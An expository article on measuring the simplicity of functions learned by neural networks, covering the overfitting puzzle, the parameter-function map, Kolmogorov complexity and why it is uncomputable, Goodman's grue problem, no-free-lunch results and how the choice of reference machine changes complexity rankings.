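# What makes a function simple? Kolmogorov complexity, its substitutes and neural networks

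## What does it mean to call a learned function simple?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples, the training data. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes. Networks are useful because this function is usually also right on inputs outside the training data, which researchers call generalization. A common explanation is that training tends to produce simple functions, and that simple functions tend to be right. This explanation needs a measure of simplicity, but researchers have not agreed on one. The best-known candidate, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but no algorithm can calculate it for every function.

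### The overfitting puzzle

Classical learning theory explains generalization by limiting what a learner can express (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on the training data and on new data. If the learner chooses from a class of functions with low capacity, meaning roughly that the class cannot fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data the gap is probably small for every function in the class at once. A learner that can fit anything has no such guarantee, and statisticians expected it to overfit, matching the accidents of its training examples and doing badly on new ones.

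In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how flexible networks are. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. An image network with 1,649,402 weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network again reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.75% on new images. Neither run used weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small, or random cropping of the images. Adding both to the true-label run raised the score on new images to 89.05%, so they help, but the network generalized without them.

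Both runs used the same architecture and training procedure, but the gap was about 14 points in one and 90 in the other. An explanation based only on these two factors is therefore incomplete. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that training can reach more than a small part of what the architecture can express, since otherwise training on random labels should have failed. Informative bounds must therefore take something else into account, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists margins, norms, compression, priors, the geometry of the data and the bias of the training algorithm as options.

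*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) restates the puzzle as a count of functions. With C classes and T test images, there are C<sup>T</sup> ways to label the test images, and a sufficiently flexible network can produce any of these labelings while fitting the training set perfectly. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and 10,000 test images, which gives 10<sup>10,000</sup> functions. Nearly all of them are useless, yet training routinely finds a good one, for reasons that *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) still describes as unclear.

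A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that score low on a stated complexity measure. The measure needs to be stated because Sterkenburg and colleagues have a serious objection to explanations that appeal to simplicity. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class, while the newer explanations concern the simplicity of one function, and they know of no comparable theorem linking that simplicity to generalization. Low capacity and simplicity are different properties. A small class can consist entirely of complicated functions, and the classical guarantee still holds for it. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet the class has infinite capacity. In their view, the newer explanations rely on the name "simplicity" where the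 older ones relied on a theorem. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature. Answering it requires specifying the measure and then checking what it predicts.

### Weights, algorithms, functions and data

People also apply "simple" to different objects: the weights, the algorithm the weights carry out, the input-output function, and the training data.

Two networks can learn the same algorithm but spread it over very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31, as on a clock with 31 hours. Every training rule that led to generalization produced the same method, in which the network represents each number as an angle, at a few different frequencies, and adds the angles. Under a standard training rule, this method occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the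 first hidden layer. When the researchers equalized the strength of the learning signal across neurons, it occupied about 254. Accuracy on new sums was 99.8% under the standard rule and 97.6% under the equalized one. Measured by the number of neurons in use, the first network is much simpler, even though both run the same algorithm and compute nearly the same function.

The algorithm is also hard to identify. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks trained on addition modulo 59 use at least two different procedures. In the "Clock" procedure, the network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles, which requires multiplication. In the "Pizza" procedure, it averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc contains the midpoint, which it can do with absolute values instead. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this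 distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They studied whole groups of neurons together, including those in two of the original trained models, and found the same disc-shaped representation in the supposed Clock as in the Pizza. They conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description at which two computations count as the same.

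Even very small networks have this problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a circuit of logic gates. Even with a perfect method for scoring the simplicity of algorithms, we would still have to decide which algorithm to score.

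Two networks that give the same output on every input compute the same function, however different they are inside. Most of the debate about generalization concerns functions because accuracy on new inputs depends only on the outputs. But nobody can write down the whole function for realistic inputs such as photographs.

A preference for simple functions helps a learner generalize only if the pattern to be learned is itself simple. Real data often have such a pattern, unlike random labels, and why they do is a separate question. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the possibility that people partly create the simplicity through the way they collect and classify things. Explaining generalization by simplicity therefore requires separate evidence that the learner prefers simple functions and that the pattern in the data is simple.

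### The parameter-function map

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) formally define the link between weights and functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Let Θ be the set of all weight settings of a given architecture and F the set of functions it can express. The parameter-function map sends each setting θ in Θ to the function f<sub>θ</sub> in F that the network computes with those weights.

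Many different settings of the weights produce the same function. One reason is that the order of the neurons within a layer does not matter. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. A network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons has (40!)<sup>2</sup>, or about 6.7 × 10<sup>95</sup>, such reorderings. Another reason is rescaling. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the size of the weights but not the function. For a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and no bias, the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to 100.01.

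Training moves through Θ, but generalization depends on which function in F the network ends up computing. The map from Θ to F turns a random choice of weights into a random choice of function. P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f, and these probabilities together form the prior over functions. The prior need not be uniform, because a function that many weight settings produce is more likely than one that few produce.

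### Three functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the map for functions that take seven bits and return one bit. Seven bits allow 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 inputs. Listing the output for each input in a fixed order gives a truth table of 128 bits, which specifies the function completely. There are therefore 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The researchers used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and checked that it can express almost all of these functions.

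Three of these functions make good test cases for any measure of simplicity:

- The constant function returns 0 on every input. Its truth table is 128 zeros.
- Parity returns 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd, and 0 otherwise. With the inputs in counting order, its table begins 01101001, and it contains 64 zeros and 64 ones. On two bits, parity is XOR.
- The random function has a table fixed by 128 tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no rule describes it more briefly than the table itself.

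Any sensible measure should rate the constant function as simple and a random function as complex. Parity is harder to classify because it can be defined in one short sentence, yet changing any single bit of any input changes the output.

The seven-bit problem is also a small example of the overfitting puzzle. Suppose a learner sees the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs and must predict the other 64. There are 2<sup>64</sup> functions, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, that fit the outputs it has seen. Only about 83 million of them, or one in 220 billion, get at least 58 of the remaining 64 outputs right. Mingard and colleagues note that a learner that chose uniformly at random among the functions that fit would do no better than chance. They trained networks on this task with targets of varying complexity, as measured by a compression method. Networks with a strong simplicity bias made far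 fewer errors on the simpler targets than networks with a weaker one, but both did poorly on very complex targets.

### Codes and probabilities

Some measures of simplicity count the bits needed to describe a function, while others are based on how probable the function is. A basic result of information theory makes the two kinds interchangeable.

A code assigns a string of bits, a codeword, to each object. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. Here is a prefix code for four objects of unequal probability:

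| Object | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The length of each codeword in bits equals -log<sub>2</sub> of its object's probability. For example, C has probability 1/8, so its codeword is -log<sub>2</sub>(1/8) = 3 bits long. The average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four codewords had the same length.

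The logarithm arises because short codewords are scarce. Once A has the codeword 0, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of all bit strings. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a share 2<sup>-L</sup> of the strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, a limit called the Kraft inequality. Probabilities also add up to 1, so it is natural to give an object of probability p the share p. Setting 2<sup>-L</sup> = p gives L = -log<sub>2</sub> p, rounded up to a whole number if necessary. If the objects occur with these probabilities, then, apart from the rounding, no other code has a shorter average length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* covers this result in its opening primer.

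Conversely, any prefix code gives an object with an L-bit codeword a weight of 2<sup>-L</sup>, and these weights behave as probabilities. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this correspondence as the formal basis for reading a complexity measure as a prior. Calling one function 10 bits simpler than another means treating it as 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as probable before seeing any data.

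The plainest code for the seven-bit functions writes out the truth table. Every function then takes 128 bits and has a probability of 2<sup>-128</sup>, so none is simpler than any other. A different code might use the codeword 0 for the constant function, 10 for parity, and 11 followed by the full table for everything else. The constant function then takes 1 bit, parity 2 bits and the random function 130. The corresponding prior gives the constant function a probability of one half and parity a probability of one quarter.

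That second code gives the expected results only because its designer built them in. The same thing can happen with networks if we define the complexity of f as -log<sub>2</sub> P(f), where P is the network's own prior over functions. By this standard, every network would favour simple functions when its weights are random, even if it generalizes terribly, because "simple" would just mean "likely for this network". Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly observe that one could describe almost any inductive bias as some kind of simplicity bias. The claim that networks have a simplicity bias is therefore informative only if the complexity measure is defined independently of the network.

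### What a useful measure would need

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, say that a simplicity measure for neural networks should apply across tasks and architectures, be computable for trained networks of realistic size, and be at least approximately differentiable, so that training can reduce it directly. They also argue for measuring the function rather than the weights, so that the score stays the same when different weights produce the same function. Their own measure fits polynomials to a network's outputs, and they judge it partly by how well it predicts the generalization gap.

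To explain generalization, a measure of simplicity must meet four requirements: it exists for any network, it can be computed, it stays the same when different weights express the same function, and it predicts generalization. The measure doesn't need to be differentiable to explain why networks generalize, though differentiability is useful to engineers.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the existing approaches to defining simplicity each have limitations. Measures based on the size of the weights can change when the weights are rescaled, as the ReLU example shows. Exact results about which solution training selects hold mainly for linear models and other restricted cases. Compression and description length apply in principle to anything but are hard to evaluate for a function computed by a neural network. One can also try to count the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network's function,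 but the count depends on the architecture and is hard to estimate for large networks.

Prediction is the hardest of the four requirements to meet, because no property of a function alone determines whether it generalizes. A constant function is about as simple as a function can be, but it is wrong on exactly half of the inputs if the true pattern is parity. At best, a measure can predict which of the functions that fit the training data will do well on new inputs, and only for the kinds of pattern that occur in practice. Averaged over all possible patterns, every learner does equally badly on inputs it has not seen (the no-free-lunch theorem). Whether a measure meets this requirement therefore has to be tested empirically, and the result may differ from one kind of data to another.

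## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and why can no program compute it?

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Kolmogorov complexity meets two of the requirements for a useful measure because it exists for every function a computer can calculate and does not depend on which weights express the function. It fails a third because no program can compute it in general.

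### The shortest program

The exact definition uses a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, with programs written as strings of bits. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine output the string x and halt. The machine must be a prefix machine, whose halting programs form a prefix code, so that the Kraft inequality applies to them. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) extends the definition to functions by defining K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f. An older version of K drops the prefix condition. For strings of n bits, the two versions differ by at most a multiple of log n, and the arguments that follow work for both.

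Regular strings have short programs. To print n zeros, a fixed instruction needs only the number n. Writing n in a form that marks its own end takes about log<sub>2</sub> n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> n bits, or 29 bits when n is a million. The first million binary digits of π look irregular, but a fixed program can calculate them given the same 29 bits, which specify where to stop. A program can print any string, even one with no pattern, by containing the whole string. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) shows that K(x) is therefore never more than the length of x, plus twice the logarithm of that length, plus a constant.

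For functions of seven bits, K(f) equals the complexity of the truth table up to a constant. Running a program for f on all 128 inputs in order produces the table, and a program that produces the table can be extended to compute f by looking up the right entry.

Very few tables have short programs. To save more than 10 bits on a table of 128 bits, a program must be at most 117 bits long. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2<sup>117</sup> = 2<sup>118</sup> - 1 strings of bits that short, and each is a program for at most one table. There are 2<sup>128</sup> tables, so fewer than 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, can be shortened by more than 10 bits. This argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, so although the choice of programming language affects which tables have short programs, most tables have none in any language.

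### Changing the machine

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two universal machines, U and V, there is a constant c such that the complexities measured on them, K<sub>U</sub>(x) and K<sub>V</sub>(x), differ by at most c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V's programs, written as a program for U that is a bits long. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then the interpreter followed by p is a program for x on U with length a + K<sub>V</sub>(x), so K<sub>U</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>V</sub>(x) + a. An interpreter in the other direction, of length b, gives K<sub>V</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>U</sub>(x) + b. The constant c is the larger of a and b, neither of which depends on x. Shen compares the construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program.

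The proof assumes that U can run the interpreter followed by an unchanged copy of p. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine for which this fails because it accepts a program only if it is written twice in a row. This machine can still compute anything other machines can, but every complexity doubles, so no constant bounds the difference. The theory therefore only allows reference machines that can simulate any other machine with a fixed number of extra bits. The theorem doesn't limit how large this number can be, and researchers disagree about how much it matters for objects as small as a 128-bit table.

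### Why no program computes K

An obvious way to find K(x) is to run every program up to about the length of x and pick the shortest one that outputs x. But some programs run forever, and no algorithm can tell in every case which ones do. This is the halting problem, and it defeats the obvious method. A separate argument is needed to show that every other method fails too:

1. Suppose some program does compute K(x) for every string x.
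2. Use it as a subroutine in a search program. Given a number n, the search goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and outputs the first string whose complexity is greater than n.
3. The search always succeeds. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so only finitely many strings have complexity n or less.
4. The search program, with n written into it, is itself a program for the string that it outputs. Its length is a fixed number of bits for the subroutine and the search, plus about 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits for n.
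5. The string therefore has a complexity greater than n and also at most about 2 log<sub>2</sub> n plus a constant. For large n this is impossible, so the program in step 1 cannot exist.

For example, suppose the fixed part takes 10,000 bits. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits in binary, and 41 in a simple code that marks its own end. A program of 10,041 bits would then output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output.

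The argument is a formal version of Berry's paradox, which Shen gives as "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words". The phrase itself has twelve words, yet it appears to define that number. The paradox arises because the word "defined" is vague in English. Defining a number by a program that outputs it is exact, so the contradiction refutes the assumption that K is computable.

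Kolmogorov stated the result in 1965 without a proof, and Vitányi thinks the first written proof may be one that Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin published in 1970. Vitányi also proves the stronger result that no program can give the correct complexity on an infinite set of strings, even if it is allowed to give no answer on the rest. The theorem does not rule out a program that works on a finite set. For example, some program contains a list of the complexities of all 2<sup>128</sup> truth tables for functions with seven input bits, but the theorem gives no way to find or recognize that program.

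### The limits of proof

Chaitin showed that mathematical proof also fails as a general way to establish the complexity of individual strings. If a formal system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory, proves only true statements, then there is a number c such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any string x at all.

The proof reuses the search, this time through the theorems of the system, which a program can list one by one. Given a number n, the program looks for a theorem stating that some particular string has complexity greater than n, and outputs that string. If such theorems existed for every n, the program and n together would describe a string of complexity greater than n in about 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits, plus a constant. This is the same contradiction, so there is some c such that no such theorem exists for any n greater than c.

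Shen roughly estimates that c is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of system and machine. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the string almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, because fewer than 1 in 2<sup>900,000</sup> strings of that length have a complexity below that. Yet no proof of this exists in arithmetic or set theory. Nobody can prove that any particular string has a complexity above c, even though counting shows that nearly all long strings do. Because 100,000 is only an upper estimate of c, we can't tell from it whether someone could prove lower bounds for tables of 128 bits.

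### Approximation from above

Upper bounds are easier to obtain, since any program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most the program's length. To find better bounds, we can run all programs up to about the length of x for t steps each and record the length of the shortest one that outputs x. As t grows, the recorded length can only fall, and it eventually equals K(x).

No test can determine in general when that point has come, because running the procedure until the test succeeded would compute K. A shorter program may still be running, and it may halt with output x after another trillion steps or never. Vitányi adds that the error has no uniform limit, and that the procedure overestimates the complexity of infinitely many strings however large t is. Programs can't approximate K from below either, because any computable lower bound on K stays under some fixed number for all strings.

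Ordinary compression software gives an upper bound on K, because the compressed file and the decompression program together form a program that outputs the original file. Vitányi considers such bounds reasonable for natural data, assuming that its regularities are mostly of the kind a good compressor finds. This assumption fails for a long run of the digits of π, where a compressor that looks for repeated patterns finds almost none and so gives a bound far above K.

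Grünwald and Vitányi point out that if a function f has infinitely many inputs and one can only query it, its Kolmogorov complexity cannot even be approximated from above. A candidate program may agree with f on every input tried so far and differ on the next. A function of seven bits has only 128 inputs, so a candidate can be checked on all of them.

### Limits on running time

K ignores how long a program takes to run, and adding a time limit makes the measure computable. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines K<sup>t</sup>(x) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Running every program for t steps gives the exact answer. The proof that K is uncomputable does not apply to K<sup>t</sup>, because a program that searches for the first string with K<sup>t</sup> greater than n must take more than t steps, so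 it does not count as a description of the string it finds. That string has a low K but a high K<sup>t</sup>.

For a truth table of 128 bits, there are about 2<sup>128</sup> programs to try, and a computer that tested 10<sup>18</sup> per second would need about 11 trillion years. Whether a much faster method exists depends on open questions in complexity theory. Deciding whether K<sup>t</sup>(x) is at most s is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, because it can check a proposed program by running it for t steps. As of October 2026, nobody had shown whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP.

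There is good reason to think that no fast method for computing K<sup>t</sup> exists, because one would break the generators that modern cryptography relies on. These generators stretch a short random key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. The long string has a short and fast program, consisting of the generator and the key, while a random string almost never has one. A fast method for computing K<sup>t</sup> would therefore distinguish the two.

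A measure can add a penalty for running time instead of setting a fixed limit. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a 1984 paper that he reposted online, defines Kt(x) as the smallest possible sum of the length of a program that outputs x and the logarithm of its running time. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the time adds one bit, so a million steps add about 20 bits. The logarithm comes from the time a search takes. Suppose a search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of L bits a share 2<sup>-L</sup> of the time. If that program needs t steps, the search finishes it after about 2<sup>L</sup> × t steps, and the logarithm of that number is L + log<sub>2</sub> t. This search also computes Kt(x), in time that grows exponentially with its value. According to Goldberg and colleagues, proving that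 no polynomial-time algorithm can compute Kt is a long-standing open problem.

For K, the information that one string contains about another is the same in both directions, up to a small error. Goldberg and colleagues note that this symmetry does not hold in general for the time-bounded versions.

### Counting every program

Besides asking for the shortest program, one can ask how likely a random program is to output x. Feed the universal machine with coin tosses as its program. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2<sup>-L</sup>, so the total probability of the output x is

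m(x) = the sum of 2<sup>-|p|</sup> over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of p. Levin's coding theorem says that K(x) = -log<sub>2</sub> m(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x. Outputs that are likely under random programs are therefore the ones that have short programs.

The shortest program for x contributes 2<sup>-K(x)</sup> to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. The rest of the proof shows that many long programs cannot make x likely unless x also has a short one. We run all programs in parallel and keep a running total for each string, adding 2<sup>-|p|</sup> whenever a program p halts. Each time the total for x passes a power of one half, we reserve a new codeword for x, about two bits longer than -log<sub>2</sub> of the total. The totals for all strings never add up to more than 1, so by the Kraft inequality a codeword of the required length is always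 available. A fixed decoding program can repeat this process and find which string a given codeword belongs to. The decoder followed by the last codeword for x is therefore a program for x of length -log<sub>2</sub> m(x) plus a constant. For instance, if x had 2<sup>50</sup> programs of 100 bits each, their total would be 2<sup>-50</sup>, and x would also have a program of 50 bits plus the constant.

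It makes sense to sum over all programs that output x because each is a way for x to arise. Suppose x and y each have one program of 20 bits, and y also has 1,024 programs of 30 bits. They are equally simple if judged by their shortest programs, but a random program is twice as likely to output y. A network's prior over functions, P(f), is a sum of the same form, with weight settings in place of programs. This similarity doesn't establish whether anything like the coding theorem holds for networks.

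On the universal machine, the theorem implies that the two measures agree for long strings, but for short strings the constant can be larger than the measures themselves. Vitányi puts it at far more than 100 bits. He uses this to criticize a popular method that runs many small Turing machines (simple model computers), counts how often each short string comes out, and converts the frequencies into values of K. The complexities being estimated are below about 20 bits, so an error of 100 bits would be far larger than the complexities themselves.

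Solomonoff's universal prior applies the same idea to prediction. It assigns each sequence of bits the probability that a universal machine, given coin tosses as input, produces output beginning with that sequence. Comparing the probabilities of the two possible continuations gives a prediction for the next bit. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the approach as a weighted mixture of predictors that includes every computable one. A predictor's score is the sum of -log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. The mixture's score is worse than that of a predictor with weight w by at most -log<sub>2</sub> w bits, however long the sequence. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits in total.

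This prior is uncomputable too, and no computable predictor can match it. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program runs the predictor and outputs a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

### Constant, parity and random

K is low for the constant function and for parity, and high for the random function. The first two have short programs that differ in one operation. Both start with the single bit 0 and double the string seven times. For the constant function, each doubling appends a copy of the string, which gives a table of 128 zeros. For parity, each doubling appends a copy with every bit flipped, so 0 becomes 01, then 0110, then 01101001, and eventually the parity table. Counting running time as well hardly changes the result, since 4,000 steps add only 12 bits to either program's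 total. The random function has a complexity of at least 118 bits with a probability of more than 1,023 in 1,024.

Parity is therefore simple as measured by K, although the constants obscure this at seven bits. A straightforward Python program that prints the parity table takes 53 characters, or 424 bits, more than three times the length of the 128-bit table. For parity on 20 bits, almost the same program takes 440 bits, while the table takes 1,048,576. As the number of input bits n increases, the complexities of the constant function and parity grow no faster than roughly log<sub>2</sub> n, while that of a random function grows like 2<sup>n</sup>.

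### How much uncomputability explains

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, nobody can state the exact complexity of a learned function, or prove that a long one is complex. An explanation of generalization may not need either. Suppose someone finds a 60-bit program for the function that training produces on the seven-bit problem. Fewer than 2<sup>61</sup> of the 2<sup>128</sup> tables have a program that short, so the learned function is simpler than all but 1 in 2<sup>67</sup> of them. This follows from an upper bound on K and a counting argument, without computing K.

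For realistic networks, the difficulty is finding a good upper bound. A network's weights give an upper bound, because the network together with the code to run it is a program for its learned function. For the image network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained, this bound is about 53 million bits, at 32 bits per weight. The bound is the same whether the network is trained on true labels or random ones, so it cannot explain why the network generalizes differently in the two cases. A useful bound would require a much shorter program and a way to check that it agrees with the network on every possible image.

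Replacing K with a computable version leaves most of this in place. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use a complexity with limits on both time and memory, which falls towards K(f) as the limits rise. They still find it unclear how to measure the complexity of the function a network computes the way one measures a program's length. Wilson (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also objects that K would not pick out useful information even if we could compute it exactly. A file of coin tosses has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length, but nothing in it helps a learner predict the next toss.

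## Does simplicity depend on the language of description?

The simplicity of any finite object depends on the language used to describe it, because the constant in the invariance theorem can be larger than the complexities being compared. The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a version of this problem, using only colour words, before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity.

### Green and grue

Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman introduced another predicate, "grue", which refers to some future time t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the same observations also fit the hypothesis that all emeralds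 are grue. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after t, which will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

Goodman uses a companion predicate, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a time. "Bleen" swaps the two colours: a thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions a time, because a green thing is one that is examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two languages are symmetrical in all their syntactic and semantic properties, so no such property can separate the predicates that support predictions from those that do not. Length can't separate them either, because "all emeralds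 are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", and each language needs a longer sentence to express the other's hypothesis.

The symmetry between the two languages is easiest to maintain when they contain only a few colour words. A speaker of the grue language who also wants a theory of light must either explain why the wavelengths change at t or redefine wavelength too. If she redefines everything, it is no longer clear that the two languages describe different facts. This is a good objection to treating grue as a problem for science as a whole, but it helps less with a learner that has only labelled examples and no theory of light.

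Goodman himself thought we prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in many more past predictions. His criterion depends on a word's history rather than the length of its definition.

### Three points and two small classes

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a numerical example. An unknown function f takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range, with all arithmetic modulo 19. We observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0).

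Most people would guess f<sub>1</sub>(x) = x, which gives 0. But the observations also fit

f<sub>2</sub>(x) = x + (x - 4)(x - 8)(x - 11) = x<sup>3</sup> - 4x<sup>2</sup> - 6x + 9,

because the added product is zero at all three points. This function gives f<sub>2</sub>(0) = 9.

Classical learning theory suggests counting hypotheses, since a small class is less likely to fit the data by accident. The straight lines form a small class and the cubics a large one, which seems to favour f<sub>1</sub>. However, f<sub>2</sub> also belongs to a class of exactly the same size as the lines:

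| Class of functions | Size | Members that fit the data | Prediction for f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>0</sub> | 361 | only f<sub>1</sub> | 0 |
| x<sup>3</sup> - 4x<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>0</sub> | 361 | only f<sub>2</sub> | 9 |
| a<sub>3</sub>x<sup>3</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>0</sub> | 130,321 | 19 functions | each value from 0 to 18 once |

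Classical guarantees require the learner to fix the class before seeing the data, which the class containing f<sub>2</sub> appears to violate because its leading terms come from a function built to fit the observations. But someone who had fixed this class in advance would have the same guarantee against overfitting as someone who had fixed the straight lines, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one class over the other. If we record each output as its difference from x<sup>3</sup> - 4x<sup>2</sup>, the class containing f<sub>2</sub> becomes the straight lines and the straight lines become cubics, just as "green" and "grue" change places.

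Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a general solution. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that rounds x down to a multiple of 10. It is easy to describe and program, but any polynomial for it modulo 19 has degree at least 10, because the function is zero at ten points without being zero everywhere.

Counting therefore shows only that a small class protects against overfitting. Its members may still all be wrong, and then the learner cannot fit even the training data. If the true function is f<sub>1</sub>, the class containing f<sub>2</sub> fails this way on most samples of three or more points, and the lines fail if the true function is f<sub>2</sub>.

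### No free lunch

The general result is a no-free-lunch theorem, which is proved by counting. Suppose a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and we have seen its value at m of the inputs. Then k<sup>n-m</sup> functions fit these observations. At any unseen input, each of the k outputs occurs in k<sup>n-m-1</sup> of these functions. In the modulo-19 example, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of these give each possible value of f(0).

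A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally probable therefore still gives each possible value of f(0) a probability of 1/19 after the observations. Testing on held-out data does not help. If the learner randomly draws functions that fit the training data until one passes the test, that function is still random on every input outside the training and test sets.

Experience with earlier problems cannot by itself teach us which functions to expect. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same count to a series of problems, with each solved problem as a single data point. However many functions we have identified in the past, the next one could be any of the k<sup>n</sup> possibilities, and each occurs in equally many continuations of the series. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it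 gives the right output for that day's input. Suppose the right function is f<sub>1</sub> and the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of the creatures still alive will survive a new input on the fourth day. Selection improves on chance only if the original population already favoured some functions over others.

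The theorem weights all functions equally, and nothing suggests that real problems are distributed that way. The theorem implies that any learner that does better than chance starts with a preference that did not come from its data.

### How large the constant can be

The choice of universal machine can reverse how Kolmogorov complexity ranks functions of seven bits, because the constant in the invariance theorem can be larger than the differences in complexity between them. For example, a machine B could run programs exactly as an ordinary universal machine A does, except that whenever the output is a table of 128 bits, B flips the bits at the positions where parity is 1. The program that prints 128 zeros on A then prints the parity table on B, and A's program for parity prints 128 zeros on B, so the constant function and parity exchange complexities. The random function stays complex, because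 flipping a fixed set of bits in a table of coin tosses gives another table of coin tosses.

Machine C flips the bits according to one particular random table, r, instead of parity. On C, r is as simple as the constant function is on A, and the constant function is as complex as r is on A, which is almost certainly at least 118 bits. C is still a universal machine, so the invariance theorem holds for A and C. But an interpreter for either machine that runs on the other has to contain r, so the theorem's additive constant is about as large as the whole range of complexities that these functions have. A programmer who uses either machine would find the other contrived. On any machine, only a few tables are simple, but which ones depends on the machine.

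Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that mixing a universal prior with any other prior that a program can approximate from below gives another universal prior, which makes such choices easy. For example, we could give 0.1% of the weight to an ordinary universal prior and 99.9% to one that always produces r. The code length of r falls to less than 0.002 bits, while that of every other string rises by only about 10 bits. They also point out that a universal machine may have no programs of m bits or fewer. The usual limit on the number of wrong predictions that Solomonoff's method makes is proportional to the complexity of the sequence, so on such a machine the limit gives no useful guarantee for the first m bits.

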